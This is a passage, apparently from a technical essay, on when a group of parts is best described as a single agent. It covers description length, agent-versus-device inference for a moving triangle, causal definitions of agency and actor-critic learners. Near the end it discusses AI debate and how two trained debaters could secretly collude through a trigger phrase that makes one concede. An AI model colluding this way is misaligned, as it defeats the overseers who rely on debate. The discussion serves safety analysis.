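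Removing the leader would break the tie between the two descriptions in a single round. Watching the robots for longer would not, because both descriptions predict the same moves in every future round while the leader is present. Taken literally, the one-agent description predicts that the agent will keep sending the remaining nine robots to the target. The leader description makes no prediction without a rule for what followers do when they have nobody to copy. Suppose each then picks a side at random. If the nine go to the target together in the next round, their moves take 0.07 bits to record under the one-agent description and 9 bits under the leader description. If they scatter, their moves still take 9 bits under the leader description, but the strict one-agent description rules that outcome out.

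The experimenter doesn't know in advance which robot to remove, and removing a follower changes nothing under either description. The obvious procedure is to remove each robot in turn, putting it back before removing the next. If the team stops coordinating only when robot 7 is gone, someone could defend the one-agent description by arguing that the agent's controls were inside robot 7. That may be correct, but it adds a part and specifies how that part affects the others, which makes it a component-level description.

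A third explanation of the joint errors is that the robots might all follow a radio beacon that gives the wrong side in five rounds, without a leader or a single chooser. Stating the rule, the beacon's error rate and its errors also takes about 34 bits. Removing any robot would leave the others unaffected, as the one-agent description also predicts, so another experiment is needed to distinguish the two. The experimenter could feed a false signal to one robot. With a beacon, only that robot would follow it, whereas an agent that picks one side for everybody would either move the whole team or ignore the signal.

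AI systems that never communicate can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In a larger set of 349 models, agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for such factors.

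Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are especially plausible. Separate systems can make the same errors without a common plan. Knowing one model's answer also saves far fewer bits than knowing one robot's move. Suppose an observer knows one model's wrong answer and knows that a second model is also wrong. Stating the second answer takes about 1.58 bits if the three wrong options are equally likely, and about 1.37 if the models agree 60 per cent of the time. If two robots always move together, stating the second robot's move takes no bits once the first is known.

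### Identical parts

A component-level description grows in proportion to the number of parts if every part needs its own entry, but not if one rule covers them all. Each robot in the first data set adds about 5.3 bits for a goal and an error rate, so describing 1,000 such robots one by one would take about 5,300 bits, not counting the bits for their moves. A single rule for all 1,000 would take about 10 bits, with 2 for the goal and 8.3 for an error rate estimated from 100,000 moves.

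The leader description is also shorter because it states the copying rule once for all nine followers. Specifying separately which robot each follower copies, and how often it makes copying errors, would add about 58 bits, for a total of about 96 bits instead of 37. That is still far shorter than the 293 bits for independent robots, but it would seem much worse than the single-agent description, only because the observer described nine identical followers separately.

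A shared description can be shorter than separate ones even when the parts differ. Suppose that in the first data set one robot avoids the target, with the same 5 per cent error rate. Describing all ten robots with a single goal now takes more bits, about 591 in total, because the odd robot appears to err 95 times. Ten separate entries still take 340 bits. Saying that nine robots seek the target and naming the one that avoids it takes about 299. Here too, someone could describe a single agent that wants nine robots at the target and one away from it, with the same description length and the same predictions.

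### Changing the prices

Specifying a goal takes 2 bits because the list contains four goals, and a list with more or fewer goals would require a different number of bits. Grünwald regards this dependence on the chosen code as the weak point of the two-part method. Log loss determines how to measure the data part, but no equally firm rule determines how to encode the models, and a model that is long in one code can be short in another.

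Suppose it takes *g* bits to describe a goal. In the first data set, the description with separate robots takes about 320 + 10*g* bits and the one with a shared rule takes about 291 + *g*, so the shared rule's advantage grows with *g*. In the second data set, the description with one agent takes about 32 + *g* bits and the one with a leader and followers takes about 35 + *g*. Both include one goal, so *g* doesn't affect which is shorter.

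The number of bits used to state the goal does affect whether the shortest description mentions a goal at all. In ordinary computer text, the phrase "go to target" takes 12 characters of 8 bits each, or 96 bits. The one-agent description would then take about 128 bits, while the goal-free statement that the robots move together would take 100. After 200 rounds with the same proportion of errors, the one-agent description would be shorter, at about 157 bits compared with 200. The fixed length of the goal phrase matters less as data accumulate, provided that the descriptions make different predictions.

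More data would not settle how many bits to allow for explaining a mechanism. Suppose that explaining how followers copy a leader takes 20 bits more than saying that one agent moves the whole team. The leader description is then about 57 bits long, which is 23 more than the single-agent description but still 236 fewer than the description of independent robots. Someone else might think that the single agent needs the longer explanation, since one chooser has to control ten separate bodies. Adding the 20 bits there instead gives 54 for the single agent and 37 for the leader. Both choices are defensible, and the robots' moves are the same in either case, so which of the two descriptions is shorter depends on the observer's choice.

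Penalizing complexity also doesn't determine what the goal is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who sees everything a person does and tries to infer both what the person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. They showed that any set of wants fits any behaviour if the observer can freely choose how wants become actions. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help enough, because reversing both parts of an explanation gives another that has the opposite wants, fits the same behaviour and is almost equally complex.

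In the first data set, describing the robots as wanting to avoid the target and failing 95 per cent of the time takes 293 bits, the same as describing them as wanting to reach it and failing 5 per cent of the time. Most people would reject the first description and insist on an error rate below one half. That requirement is reasonable, but it comes from people, not from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions and conclude that observers cannot do without them.

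Shum and colleagues gave every possible team structure the same probability before the hunters moved, which amounts to assigning each the same number of bits. In one scene, people identified two hunters as a team sooner than the computer did, and raising the initial probability of cooperation brought the computer's results closer to people's judgments. People may assign fewer bits to a team than to a set of individuals, and so need less evidence to conclude that they are seeing a team.

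The robots' behavior can also be described without the word "goal". The target is on one of two sides, so there are exactly four rules for responding to it, one for each of the four goals. "It wants to reach the target" and "it moves to whichever side the target is on" make identical predictions and take 2 bits each. A short description without a goal is possible in a larger world too. If robot and target could each stand at any of 100 points on a line, a table with a move for every combination would have 10,000 entries, while the goal would stay as short as before. But the rule "move right if the target is to your right, otherwise left" is also short, and it doesn't mention a goal.

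## A moving triangle described as an agent or a device

Predictions based on a goal can be the same as those based on a rule that mentions no goal. When they differ, an observer can calculate which description the behaviour supports. Orseau and colleagues calculated how strongly the behaviour of a triangle moving around a grid favours describing it as an agent over a device. This seems to be the first direct calculation of its kind, and it can be extended to a group of triangles.

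The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay in fixed places. The experimenters controlled the triangle, so it had no wants of its own to discover. They asked only which kind of description assigned its moves a higher probability.

### Two ways to predict the next move

The device description uses what is in the cell ahead of the triangle and the direction of the triangle's last move. The cell can be empty or contain a wall or one of the four balloons, and there are four directions, which makes 24 contexts. A strict rule assigns one move to each context, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. One of them is to keep going until there is a wall ahead and then turn.

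Orseau and colleagues gave each context its own probabilities for the four moves and averaged over all possible values of those probabilities, rather than trying these rules one by one. If the triangle has made a certain move on *k* of its *n* visits to a context, this average gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4) that it will make the same move on the next visit.

On one path, for example, the triangle faced a wall after moving up on four occasions, and each time it went right. The formula gives "right" a probability of 1/4 on the first occasion, then 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. These multiply to 1/35, so the log loss is ln 35, or 3.56. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 each time would have lost 5.55. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so one unit of loss is about 1.44 bits.)

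The agent description gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a program uses the map to work out which moves lead to the balloon soonest. The triangle takes one of these moves with probability 1 − ε, as in the example of the airline's four fares. Since ε is unknown, the description averages over all values from 0 to 1.

If there is always exactly one best move and the triangle takes it every time, the loss for that goal after *T* moves is ln(*T* + 1). For 30 moves this is 3.4. Averaging over four goals adds at most ln 4, or 1.4, so the total is at most 4.8. Guessing at random would give a loss of 41.6. When two moves are equally good, each gets half of the probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss.

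Both descriptions predict each move using only the moves before it. The total loss therefore already measures how well they predict new moves, so there is no need to hold out part of the path.

### Six paths

| Path | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
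| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 if it may switch goals, 92.14 if not |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The triangle ran in circles for 25 moves. The agent description did worse than random guessing, which would have had a loss of 34.7. The device description did well because the triangle kept returning to the same few contexts and making the same move in each.

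The slow route took 66 moves, though the shortest takes 36. The agent description still did better, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a triangle reacting only to the cell ahead would be unlikely to get there. The model counts every detour as an error, because it assumes that the triangle knows the whole map. But an agent may take a detour because it is wrong about where the corridors lead. The paper's general theory allows for agents that learn about their surroundings, but the six calculations do not.

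The wall-following result is less convincing than the gap in the table suggests. Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, and they reply that a short turning rule explains the path without any wants. But the only goals on their list were the four balloons, so the loss of 45.55 shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, not how well a goal such as staying next to a wall would have predicted its moves.

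The device description was also restricted to the cell ahead and the last move, while the agent description had the full map. A description of a device that sensed the direction of the shortest path to the magenta balloon and moved that way could predict the straight path about as well as the agent description did.

On the path where the goal changes, the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If the triangle is described as an agent with a single fixed goal, much of this path counts as a mistake, and the loss is almost 28 units higher than for the device description. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). If the agent never changes its goal, this adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the loss, which is under 4 units for 50 moves. On this path it reduced the loss by 62 units, making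 it much lower than the device description's.

The calculation also gives the most probable goal at each step. By about step 10, when the triangle entered a corridor, it was fairly clearly not going to the magenta balloon, but it was unclear which of the others it was going to. After the turn, the green balloon became clearly the most probable goal only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

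Orseau and colleagues did not give the device the same freedom to change its rule halfway. Doing so seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 34 units, but it would have made the comparison fairer. The aims of committees and companies change over the years, so describing one as a single agent with a permanent goal may do worse in a comparison for the same reason that the fixed-goal agent did.

All six calculations use one fixed map. Moving the magenta balloon while the triangle is on its way would be a harder test. The agent description predicts that the triangle will change course, and the device description predicts that it will carry on until it meets a wall or a balloon. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how well past behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, such as a changed map, even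 assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

### From losses to a probability

To turn the losses into a probability, Orseau and colleagues gave the two descriptions an equal chance before the first move. Let *M*<sub>g</sub> be the probability that the agent description assigned to the whole path, and *M*<sub>d</sub> the probability that the device description assigned to it. By Bayes' rule, the equal starting chances cancel, and

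*P*(agent | path) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>).

For the straight path, *M*<sub>g</sub> is e<sup>−11.31</sup>, or about 1.2 in 100,000, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is e<sup>−18.16</sup>, or about 1.3 in 100 million. The first number is about 944 times the second, so the probability of an agent is 944/945, or 99.9 per cent.

This answer depends on the starting chances. An observer who thought beforehand that only one moving object in a thousand is an agent would finish at about 49 per cent. After watching the slow route, the same observer would be 99 per cent sure of an agent, because the losses there differ by 11.49, which favours an agent by almost 98,000 to one. So the slow route is stronger evidence for an agent than the perfect one. The probability measures how sure the observer should be, not how well the triangle pursues its goal.

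For wall following, the two losses differ by 25.46, but the paper gives the difference as 17.24, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. With either difference, the odds favor the device description by at least 30 million to one.

The random path shows that the method can give a high probability to a bad description, because the two probabilities always add up to one. The device description has a probability of 92 per cent there, although guessing would have had a lower total loss than either description, about 139 over the 100 moves.

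Two later proposals compare goal-based descriptions with chance instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) subtracts the score of random guessing from the score of the best forecast that a given goal supports. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures how much more likely a behaviour is to result from picking a goal and then a nearly optimal way to pursue it than from picking a behaviour at random. Random moves should score poorly on both measures. But beating chance is easier than beating a good rival description. On the slow route, the agent description beat guessing by about 19 units, and the device description also beat it, by 8.

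### Including every possible program

Orseau and colleagues chose the short lists of 24 contexts and four goals. They also considered the opposite extreme, in which the device description includes every rule a computer can follow. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for such cases, which gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

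This blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because some of the programs plan. Suppose that a 1,000-bit program can take any goal and output the best moves for it. An agent description with a 20-bit goal then has an equivalent device description of 1,020 bits, which makes exactly the same predictions. However long the observer watches, the device description never needs more than about 1,000 extra bits. In a programming language with a built-in planning instruction, it might need only a few.

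The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which also reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) studied a version that gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>/*t* if it runs for *t* steps. A program that plans for a billion steps loses about 30 bits, and one that reacts in a thousand steps loses about 10. Filan and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, programs much slower than the fastest suitable one contribute almost nothing. An agent rewritten as a device is therefore penalized if it plans slowly. But the penalty grows with the logarithm of the running time, so it is large only when planning takes vastly longer than reacting.

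Orseau and colleagues noticed that this creates the opposite problem. Their agent description puts no penalty on the time needed to work out the best moves, so penalizing only slow devices may make almost everything look like an agent. They suggested giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>, so that a 20-bit goal counts as 40 bits. Filan and colleagues showed that Schmidhuber's original prior also counts a program's length twice, so the change would treat goals and programs alike in that respect. There would still be no penalty for the agent's planning time.

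None of the six calculations used either prior. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, and Filan and colleagues' method for computing theirs takes doubly exponential time.

### Separating goals from errors

As with the ten robots, preferring simple explanations doesn't settle what the triangle wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call what a person wants a reward, and they call whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including mistakes, a planner.

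Three pairs of planner and reward always fit. Applied to the triangle, they are:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- It wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and it always does what it wants most at that moment.
- It wants to avoid exactly those moves, and it always does what it wants least.

These pairs are absurd, but they are among the simplest available. A planner and a reward that fit the behaviour are enough to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair needs only a program for the behaviour and a few more instructions.

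A description that people would accept is probably more complex, because it has to specify how and when the person errs. In one experiment, people's offers for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgments about what is rational. They also considered penalties for computing time, like the one in the speed prior, and found that these do not help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the behaviour alone.

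Orseau and colleagues avoid most of this by fixing the planner in advance and giving it errors that have no pattern. But they allow every error rate up to 1, so a triangle that never takes the best move towards the magenta balloon can still count as wanting it. Over 100 such moves, with exactly one best move each time, the agent description has a loss of at most 116 units, compared with 139 for guessing.

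Looking inside a system can help identify its goal when its behaviour fits more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning as a program could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the labels in the program meant what they seemed to mean.

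### Consistency instead of prediction

Some researchers ask whether a system can be an agent before asking whether that description predicts best. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how the system works inside. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state, then checks whether the system responds to new information by moving to a state with the belief that Bayes' rule requires, and whether its action is the best one given that belief and a stated goal.

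For example, a machine might add one to a counter whenever it sees a red ball and subtract one whenever it sees a blue ball. An observer can interpret the counter as the machine's confidence that the balls come from a mostly red urn. That interpretation would fail if the counter went down for red balls. The belief must be consistent but doesn't have to be true, so the interpretation works even if there is no urn.

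This test can rule out a careless account of what a system believes, but it is much less useful for choosing among accounts because so many pass. McGregor and colleagues proved that, for every system whose behaviour involves no chance, some combination of beliefs and goal makes that behaviour the only best one. The circling triangle passes if we attribute to it the belief that one step off the circle would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. They call the result a "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. In the paper's technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

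The theorem rules out finding behaviour that only an agent could produce. It is a weaker objection to comparing descriptions by how well they predict. The strange belief attributed to the circling triangle has to list the circle move by move, so it predicts nothing that the rule for circling doesn't. An observer who starts with a limited list of goals, or gives complicated goals less weight, can still find that one description predicts better. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine which of the permitted interpretations is better, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on what an agent can remember or compute.

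Consistency can still rule out predictions that look reasonable. McGregor and colleagues consider an agent that wants to succeed at least once. Nine times out of ten it succeeds on its first step and enters room X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y, where only action B would bring success. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and its action no longer matters. An observer might still expect A, because the agent is probably in X.

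### Where to draw the boundary

Orseau and colleagues take it as given that the triangle is the system and the grid is its environment, with fixed inputs and outputs. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer must always make such choices before judging whether a system is an agent. The observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel, Barreto and colleagues call these four decisions a reference frame.

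The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. Identifying a system's goal is no easier than drawing its boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. An observer can dismiss that goal as meaningless only with a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether the goal is useful for prediction.

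Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for at least some of the four decisions. Once two observers agree on which moves to predict and how to score the predictions, they can compare lists of goals, and one list will predict better. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame. The boundary is harder to settle this way because moving it can change what there is to predict. If one observer predicts the movement of the person's hand and another predicts the movement of the stick's tip, their losses are not comparable.

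Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also deny that goal-directedness is an objective quantity. They say that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or within a certain time, and a single match may be consistent with all three goals. Orseau and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they describe their probability as subjective. Comparing descriptions of a group requires only that one model fit the same behaviour better than another.

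### Several triangles

To apply the calculation to a group, an observer first has to replace single moves with joint moves. Two triangles have 16 possible joint moves at each step, and ten have more than a million. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) warns that treating several agents as one combined agent scales badly for this reason. It adds that a group model may be worthwhile when the members' choices are partly random but correlated, or when the members form a team with roles and an agreed plan.

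The device description grows even faster. If each triangle has 24 contexts, two have 576 joint contexts and ten have about 63 trillion. Most of these would never occur twice, so the description could not learn from them. A one-agent description could then easily beat the device description because the latter is too large to learn. A fairer device model would give each triangle its own short rule, which could perhaps also depend on the triangle's nearest neighbours.

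The observer also needs a description in which each member is an agent. Orseau and colleagues have no such category, because they compare one agent with one device. Researchers may also leave it out to keep the model simple. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) treats a person and a robot assistant as a single mind with one goal and one plan, to avoid modelling what each thinks the other is thinking. That simplification is sensible for a pair known to be cooperating, but using it here would assume that the group is best described as one agent, which is what the comparison is supposed to test.

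Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell a piece of cheese and see each other's choices. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's answer depends on what it thinks the first expects of it. Standard methods look for a combination of strategies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

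Shum and colleagues limited how deep such reasoning could go to keep the computation manageable for three hunters. To predict one hunter, their program fixes the others' strategies, treats those hunters as moving parts of the environment and solves an ordinary single-agent problem. It can also combine two hunters into a team and compute the third's response to that team. In a second experiment, people predicted the hunters' next moves. The program's predictions matched theirs better when it could include teams than when each hunter responded to the others only as individuals. This experiment also compared the program with human judgments, not with real hunters. Shum and colleagues say that their method scales poorly as agents are added.

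Leaving out the description with several agents can make an observer confident in the wrong answer. Suppose that the moves of two triangles have a loss of 90 under a device description, 40 under a one-agent description and 35 under a description of two agents with separate goals. An observer who compares only the first two descriptions will be practically certain that the pair is a single agent. If the observer compares all three and gives them equal probabilities at the start, the probability of a single agent is about 0.7 per cent.

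## An actor and a critic that together seek reward

The calculations for the triangle did not test the descriptions by intervention. The clearest worked example of such a test uses a system with only two parts, an actor and a critic. Researchers have proved that this pair can be treated as a single agent, as long as nobody makes certain kinds of change.

Actor-critic learners are a common type of reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The program then adjusts the critic to bring its prediction closer to the reward it received.

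The actor's utility is the score the critic gives its action, whatever reward follows. The critic's utility is minus the square of its prediction error, so correctly predicting no reward gives it the same utility as correctly predicting a large one. Together they seem to maximise reward, although neither part does.

### Two levers

Suppose the actor can pull a left or a right lever. A light then turns red or green, and the program receives a reward of 1 or 0. The left lever turns the light green 20 per cent of the time and the right lever 90 per cent. The reward is 1 after a green light 70 per cent of the time and after a red light 10 per cent.

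The average reward is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 for the left lever and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 for the right. A critic that minimises its average squared error will give the levers these scores. (If a reward has probability *p* and the critic predicts *q*, the average squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*.) The actor therefore pulls the right lever.

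The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that red is rewarded 70 per cent of the time and green 10 per cent. The right lever is now worth 0.16 and the left 0.58. At first the actor keeps pulling the right lever, because that lever's score is still 0.64. As rewards become rarer, the critic lowers the score. Once it drops below the left lever's score of 0.22, the actor switches to the left lever, and the critic raises that lever's score to about 0.58. Although the actor never used the reward and the critic never chose a lever, the pair has found the better lever, as a reward-maximising agent would.

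### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Whether the actor, the critic or the pair is an agent depends on how "agent" is defined. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition, in which an agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

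Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up in the opposite square from the one it chose. Choosing the right-hand square gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing the left-hand square gets it 30 per cent of the time. If the mouse instead slips three-quarters of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose the left-hand square.

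The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for example because the experimenter leaves the new ice in place for many trials. Changing the ice for a single trial, without warning, shows only where the mouse goes out of habit.

Two further experiments help to identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The mouse also stops responding to where the cheese is when its choice no longer affects its position, so it had been responding because its choice affected whether it got the cheese.

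Kenton and colleagues offer this as an improvement on the method that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle, which relies only on what a system actually does and so may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. But the causal definition requires experiments, or enough knowledge of the system to predict their results.

Surprisingly, a thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a trained program that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is.

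### Neither part tries to influence the light

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, gives a test for whether an agent has a reason to influence something. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. AI safety researchers rely on this test. *MONA* (2025), for example, uses it to show that a proposed training method gives an AI system no incentive to control the states and rewards of later steps.

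For the actor, the chain runs from the lever to the critic's score for that lever, without passing through the light. For the critic, the chain runs from its scores to its prediction and then to its error. The light and the reward also affect that error, but the critic's scores affect the light and the reward only if the actor responds to the scores. Neither part alone has an incentive to influence the light, but together they pull whichever lever is more likely to produce the rewarded colour.

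The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a version of this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt the test. In his version, the critic was the only agent in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents, so a test designed for one agent does not apply. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also notes that work on incentives had been limited to one agent making one decision.

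Kenton and colleagues then drew a simpler diagram, in which one agent chooses a lever, the lever affects the light and the light affects the reward. This chain does pass through the light, so the expected incentive appears. They called the diagram an accurate but less detailed description of the same system and gave no argument for this. If analysts may merge two agents whenever the result looks right, they can get almost any answer from the test.

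### Replacing the pair with one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond supplied the missing proof. Their models have two layers of variables. The first contains events, such as the lever pulled, the colour of the light and the reward. The second contains the rule behind each event: how often each lever turns the light green, how often each colour brings a reward, how the critic scores the levers and how the actor chooses. Because the rules are variables too, an experimenter can change one rule and see which others change in response.

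The models also need a rationality relation, which lists, for every combination of the other rules, the rules that a rational agent with a given utility could adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which allows only the rules with the highest expected utility when all the other rules stay fixed. If the scores are 0.22 for the left lever and 0.64 for the right, the actor's list contains only "pull right". If they are equal, it contains both levers. A part is an agent with a given utility if the rule it follows is always on the list for that utility.

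We can next use causal abstraction to compare the two-part model with a simpler one, which may leave variables out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a neural network with 13 variables that implements a logical circuit with seven. Four of the network's variables have no counterpart in the circuit, which is allowed as long as the rest match after translation.

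In the lever example, the analyst matches the lever, the light and the reward to the same three variables in the simple model, which has no counterpart for the critic. The analyst also matches the interventions, so changing how often green yields a reward in one model corresponds to making the same change in the other. The simple model is a valid replacement if both models give the same probabilities for the lever, the light and the reward, both without intervention and after every permitted intervention.

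| Change | Critic's scores (left, right) | The pair pulls | One reward-seeking agent pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22, 0.64 | right | right |
| Swap the rewards for red and green | 0.58, 0.16 | left | left |
| Swap the effects of the two levers | 0.64, 0.22 | left | left |
| Swap both | 0.16, 0.58 | right | right |
| Swap the rewards but freeze the critic | 0.22, 0.64 | right | left |

The first four rows would match for any other probabilities too. The core of the proof is that the critic's score for a lever equals the average reward from pulling it, so choosing the higher score is the same as choosing the higher average reward. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that one agent whose utility is the reward can replace the pair, which justifies using the simpler diagram and concluding that there is an incentive to influence the light.

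The last row is consistent with the theorem, because freezing the critic is not one of the interventions the theorem permits. The one-agent model has no critic, so it wrongly predicts that the program will pull the left lever and earn 0.58 on average. The program will actually pull the right lever and earn an average of 0.16. An engineer can safely use the one-agent description when planning to change only the rewards, but needs the two-part description when planning to edit the critic or worried that somebody will tamper with it.

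The proof also assumes that the critic has the correct score for both levers, including the one the actor never pulls. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because its error depends only on the lever pulled. Suppose the critic starts with the original scores and the experimenter raises the reward rate for red to 90 per cent, leaving green at 70. The right lever is now worth 0.72 and the left 0.86. The critic raises its score for the right lever to 0.72, but its score for the left stays at 0.22 because the actor never tries that lever. Each part is doing as well as it can given the other, but the actor keeps pulling the worse lever.

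Real learners reduce this problem by occasionally trying other actions. Jørgensen and colleagues say that their models describe the points where the parts' rules fit together, but do not naturally describe how learning reaches those points. They also say that several learners adapting to one another may cycle without settling. The one-agent description of an actor-critic program is therefore most reliable once the program has learned accurate scores, and less reliable just after something has changed.

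### An agent that wants nothing

The definition of an agent used in this proof has a loophole because it allows a constant utility, which assigns the same number to every outcome. Like a goal that is achieved whatever happens, a constant utility makes anything the system does a rational response. The rock in the pipe therefore counts as a perfectly rational agent.

This description never makes a false prediction because it rules nothing out. For the two levers, it allows either one in every situation. A forecaster using only this description would have to give each lever a probability of one half, and would lose 1 bit per pull.

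Jørgensen and colleagues respond by defining a non-trivial agent. Such a system must be rational for some utility, and it must also respond differently to the same information under at least two settings of the other rules. The rock doesn't meet the second requirement, but the reward-seeking agent in the simple model does, because swapping the rewards makes it pull a different lever.

The requirement excludes things that never respond, but it allows constant utilities. A faulty actor might switch levers whenever the experimenter alters the rewards, whether or not switching helps. With a constant utility, it is still rational by definition, and it responds, so it counts as a non-trivial agent. The experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe would exclude it, because it would keep switching levers even if the levers had no effect on the light.

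*Measuring Goal-Directedness* deals with constant utilities differently, by measuring how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For example, a simpler mouse might see where the cheese is and go towards it 80 per cent of the time. The goal of getting cheese then scores 0.19, in natural-log units, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards it. A constant utility predicts random movement and scores zero. But a goal defined by the system's own actions still gets the maximum score if the system is deterministic, so the paper lets analysts restrict the goals they consider to those about something else, such as the cheese.

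This kind of score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in familiar conditions, whereas the definition of a non-trivial agent gives only a yes or no. A goal can still score well if it happens to fit behaviour only in those conditions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that interventions might distinguish such goals from real ones.

### Parts that never adapt

Conversely, Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that parts whose rules never respond to changes in any other rule cannot together form a non-trivial agent in the simpler model.

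The result also assumes that every change to the rules of the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the translation keeps all the information about whatever directly affects the group's behaviour. To see why the second assumption matters, imagine a team of sorting machines that always sends heavy parcels left and light parcels right. If the simple model records that a parcel arrived but not its weight, then a change from heavy parcels to light ones will make the team seem to have changed its rule, so it will look like an adaptive agent.

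Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that someone can judge who is right. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents, so it would be useful to show that they are not working together toward some other goal.

This result would give only limited reassurance. It applies to debaters with fixed rules, not to those that keep adapting to each other, and a fixed rule can still be to concede whenever the opponent sends a certain phrase. Two programs trained together could carry out a joint plan in this way after their training ended. Under the causal definition, the agent would then be the training process, as with the thermostat and its designers, but the debate would be no safer.

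### What the modeller still has to choose

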